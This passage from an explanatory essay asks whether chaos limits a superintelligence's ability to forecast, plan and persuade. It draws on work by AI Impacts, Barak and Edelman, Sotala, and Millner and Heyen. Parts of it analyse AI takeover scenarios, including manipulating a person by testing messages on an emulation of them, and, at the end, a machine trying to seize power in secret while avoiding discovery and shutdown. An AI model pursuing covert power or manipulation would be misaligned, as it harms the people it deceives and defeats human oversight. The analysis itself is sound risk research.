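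AI Impacts also suggests that chaos may be essential to some of what brains do, because otherwise evolution would probably have removed more of it. But a computer program can get irregular behaviour from a random number generator. To show that chaos is a barrier to human-level AI, someone would have to name a mental ability that needs chaos and that random numbers could not support.

A superintelligence could try to manipulate a person by emulating them, testing thousands of messages on the emulation and sending the one that worked best. Chaos might well defeat this method, but ordinary persuasion relies on stable traits and typical reactions. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites research in which software judged people's personalities from their Facebook likes slightly more accurately than their friends did. A persuader can also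 adjust each message to the person's last response, which requires forecasting only one reply at a time. AI Impacts proposed checking how well the most effective human brainwashing works, but had not done so. Until someone does, chaos is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence could control a person precisely over the long term, but only a weak reason to doubt that it could be superhumanly persuasive.

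The same page considers acausal trade, in which two agents cooperate even though they cannot communicate, because each predicts what the other will do. Chaos would rule out trades that depend on unpredictable details of the other agent's behaviour. Agents could still follow general norms that do not require a detailed model of each other.

### Does intelligence matter less over long horizons?

In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. A sophisticated forecaster easily beats a crude one at short range, but the advantage shrinks as the lead time grows, until neither can do better than a simple rule of thumb. They call large societies chaotic in this sense, without claiming that societies meet the mathematical definition of chaos.

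Barak and Edelman argue against the scenario in which AI systems with long-term goals take control from humanity. They point out that such systems would have to compete with people who also have powerful AI, at least for short-term tasks such as engineering and hacking. They imagine two companies, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. The AI chief executive might follow a strategy too intricate to explain, as a chess program may sacrifice its queen because of a vast tree of possible replies. Barak and Edelman expect such strategies to help much less in an unpredictable world than in chess, so they think the human-led company could keep up.

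As evidence, they cite Swedish men's average scores on the army's cognitive tests, grouped by later occupation. The average for all men is about 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.

| Occupation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 |
| Economists | 7.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 |
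| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 |

Barak and Edelman infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer planning horizons, because otherwise leaders would come from the top 0.1% in intelligence. The data only weakly support this. Medical schools select for academic ability, while voters and company boards also want other qualities. Among the chief executives, those who run larger companies have higher scores. The division of jobs by planning horizon is also debatable, since a scientist may pursue one problem for decades while a politician thinks mainly about the next election.

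AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence brings smaller gains in a chaotic system, but disagrees that the best long-range decisions need less skill, because good rules of thumb can be very hard to find. It also notes that the Swedish scores would look the same if chief executives had to trade some intelligence for charisma. AI Impacts thinks humans with narrow AI tools are unlikely to compete effectively with a superintelligence, because many things that people do badly are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems.

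Sotala cites a long study of gifted American children that found ability still made a difference within the top 1%. About 3% of the top quarter of that 1% later won tenure at a leading American university, compared with 0.4% of the bottom quarter. This shows that greater intelligence still helps well above the average, but it does not refute Barak and Edelman, who count research as short-term work.

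### Plans that do not need the forecast

Critics of the argument from chaos object that people manage to plan without long-range predictions of chaotic systems. To show that chaos would stop a machine from overtaking humanity, someone would have to show that people have already found most of the predictable structure in the world, and that no plan can avoid depending on the unpredictable parts. Heninger and Johnson argue only that some skills have low ceilings, so the objection applies mainly to people who draw a more reassuring conclusion from their work.

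A capable planner would also prefer plans whose success does not depend on anything unpredictable. For example, a government that wants fewer hurricane deaths can stop subsidising insurance for houses on exposed coasts, which helps wherever storms strike 20 years from now.

Frequent correction can also replace long forecasts, as it does for someone balancing a broom. Speed, accurate forecasts and strong interventions are partly interchangeable, so a controller that reacts fast enough can manage with crude predictions and small pushes. Tiny pushes have large effects in chaotic systems, so some critics say these systems are easy to steer, but that holds only while the controller can keep observing and correcting the system and nobody else is pushing back. Other people may react and undo a small push before it has grown.

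Sotala reaches a similar view. He thinks it "surely impossible" for an AI to make one plan that covers every possibility, but expert game players do not work out the whole game in advance either. They beat novices because they respond better to each new position, and an AI could have the same advantage over people. The brain's energy use and the width of the birth canal also restrict human intelligence, so he sees no reason why the limits of prediction should lie at the human level.

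### What forecasting tournaments measure

Sotala's main evidence that people are not at the limit comes from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers forecast political and economic events. Its organisers scored them with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gave probability f to what happened scores

2(1 − f)².

A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. After the first year, the best participants, known as superforecasters, averaged 0.25, the score a forecaster would get by always giving the true outcome a probability of 65%. The others averaged 0.37, which corresponds to 57%. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07, which corresponds to 81%.

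Superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead. They also beat professional analysts who had access to classified information. Sotala thinks an AI could improve on superforecasters by following many lines of enquiry at once. People's mental simulations usually include about three causal factors, while computer models can have thousands of variables.

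The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the project, had earlier found that experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who study human judgement, concluded that such forecasting was impossible. Sotala is less sure, because weather forecasting also relied largely on guesswork until theories and measurements improved.

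Forecasting tournaments now include AI systems, but their scores do not measure the limit that chaos places on forecasting. If a new system beats everyone else, this shows that earlier forecasters had not reached the limit, but not how far away it is. If progress stops, the cause might be chaos, missing data or a weakness that all the systems share. Nobody can run history twice from slightly different states, as researchers do with a weather model in a twin experiment. Scores also depend on how difficult the questions are and how soon they are resolved. An AI may do well by copying the odds on a prediction market or, in tests on past events, by reproducing an answer from its training data.

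### How far ahead does an adaptable planner need to see?

Even if nobody knows how far ahead human affairs can be predicted, we can ask how much long-range accuracy is worth. The economists Millner and Heyen built a model to study this question in *Prediction* (2018; final version 2021). The model describes a decision-maker such as a company or a town council, and they do not mention AI.

In each period, the decision-maker chooses a number X, which should be as close as possible to a changing target θ. Changing X is also costly. The loss in each period is

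½(Xₙ₊₁ − θ)² + ½α(Xₙ₊₁ − Xₙ)²

where α is the cost of adjustment. Because this cost rises with the square of the change, one large adjustment costs more than several small ones. Early warning is therefore valuable, which favours long-range forecasts. In every period the decision-maker receives new forecasts of all future targets, each with an accuracy that depends only on its lead time.

The best choice is a weighted average of the present setting and the expected targets:

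Xₙ₊₁ = aXₙ + b₀μ₀ + b₁μ₁ + b₂μ₂ + …

Here μₜ is the target expected t periods from now, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose α is 3, which Millner and Heyen consider fairly high, and the decision-maker values each period 5% less than the one before. The present setting then gets a weight of 58%, the current target 19%, and the next three targets 11%, 6% and 3%. The target ten periods ahead gets about 0.05%.

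Millner and Heyen compared the value of different forecasts by giving the decision-maker a fixed amount of accuracy to divide among lead times. Most of it went to forecasts one to four periods ahead. Even with very high adjustment costs, hardly any went to forecasts more than ten periods ahead.

This result depends on forecasts being updated. When Millner and Heyen ignored how later forecasts correct earlier ones, long-range accuracy often seemed more valuable, because the distant future is more uncertain and an early warning saves money. But a poor forecast for ten periods ahead does little harm if a good one arrives before the decision-maker has to act. A period is the time between forecast updates, so ten periods might be ten days for daily weather forecasts or two and a half years for quarterly inflation forecasts.

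The model leaves out several things that matter to a very powerful planner. The loss depends only on the distance from the target, so there are no catastrophes or points of no return. The decision-maker cannot influence the target, whereas a superintelligence might change its surroundings and provoke others to react. In the model, information about the target's position on one date is also no help in predicting its position on any other date.

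The result also doesn't apply to a choice that nobody can revise. A summary from the American Economic Association, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), gives the example of farmers, who cannot switch crops halfway through the season if the weather is bad. When they plant, they need a forecast for the whole season.

### One exact forecast or many corrections

Suppose a planner must keep a chaotic system within some tolerance for 20 doubling times. If it can act only at the start, its initial error can be at most about a millionth of the tolerance. If it can measure and correct the system every two doubling times, each error can be as large as a quarter of the tolerance. Frequent correction therefore greatly reduces the precision the planner needs, provided that it can push the system hard enough.

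The same comparison applies to a plan with separate stages. Suppose a plan has 20 stages, each with a 90% chance of working. If the planner must commit to everything in advance, the whole plan succeeds only 12% of the time. If it can notice failures and try again as often as necessary, success depends on how many failures are irreversible:

| Share of failures that end the plan | Chance that all 20 stages succeed |
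|---|---|
| All | 12% |
| Half | 34% |
| One in five | 64% |
| One in twenty | 90% |
| None | 100% |

The probability that a given attempt works is the same in every row. A planner that recovers from most of its failures can complete a long plan even if it can forecast only one stage ahead. Chaos is a much greater obstacle when a single mistake is final. A machine that tried to seize power in secret might face many such mistakes, far more than a machine managing a warehouse, because people who discovered the attempt could shut it down.
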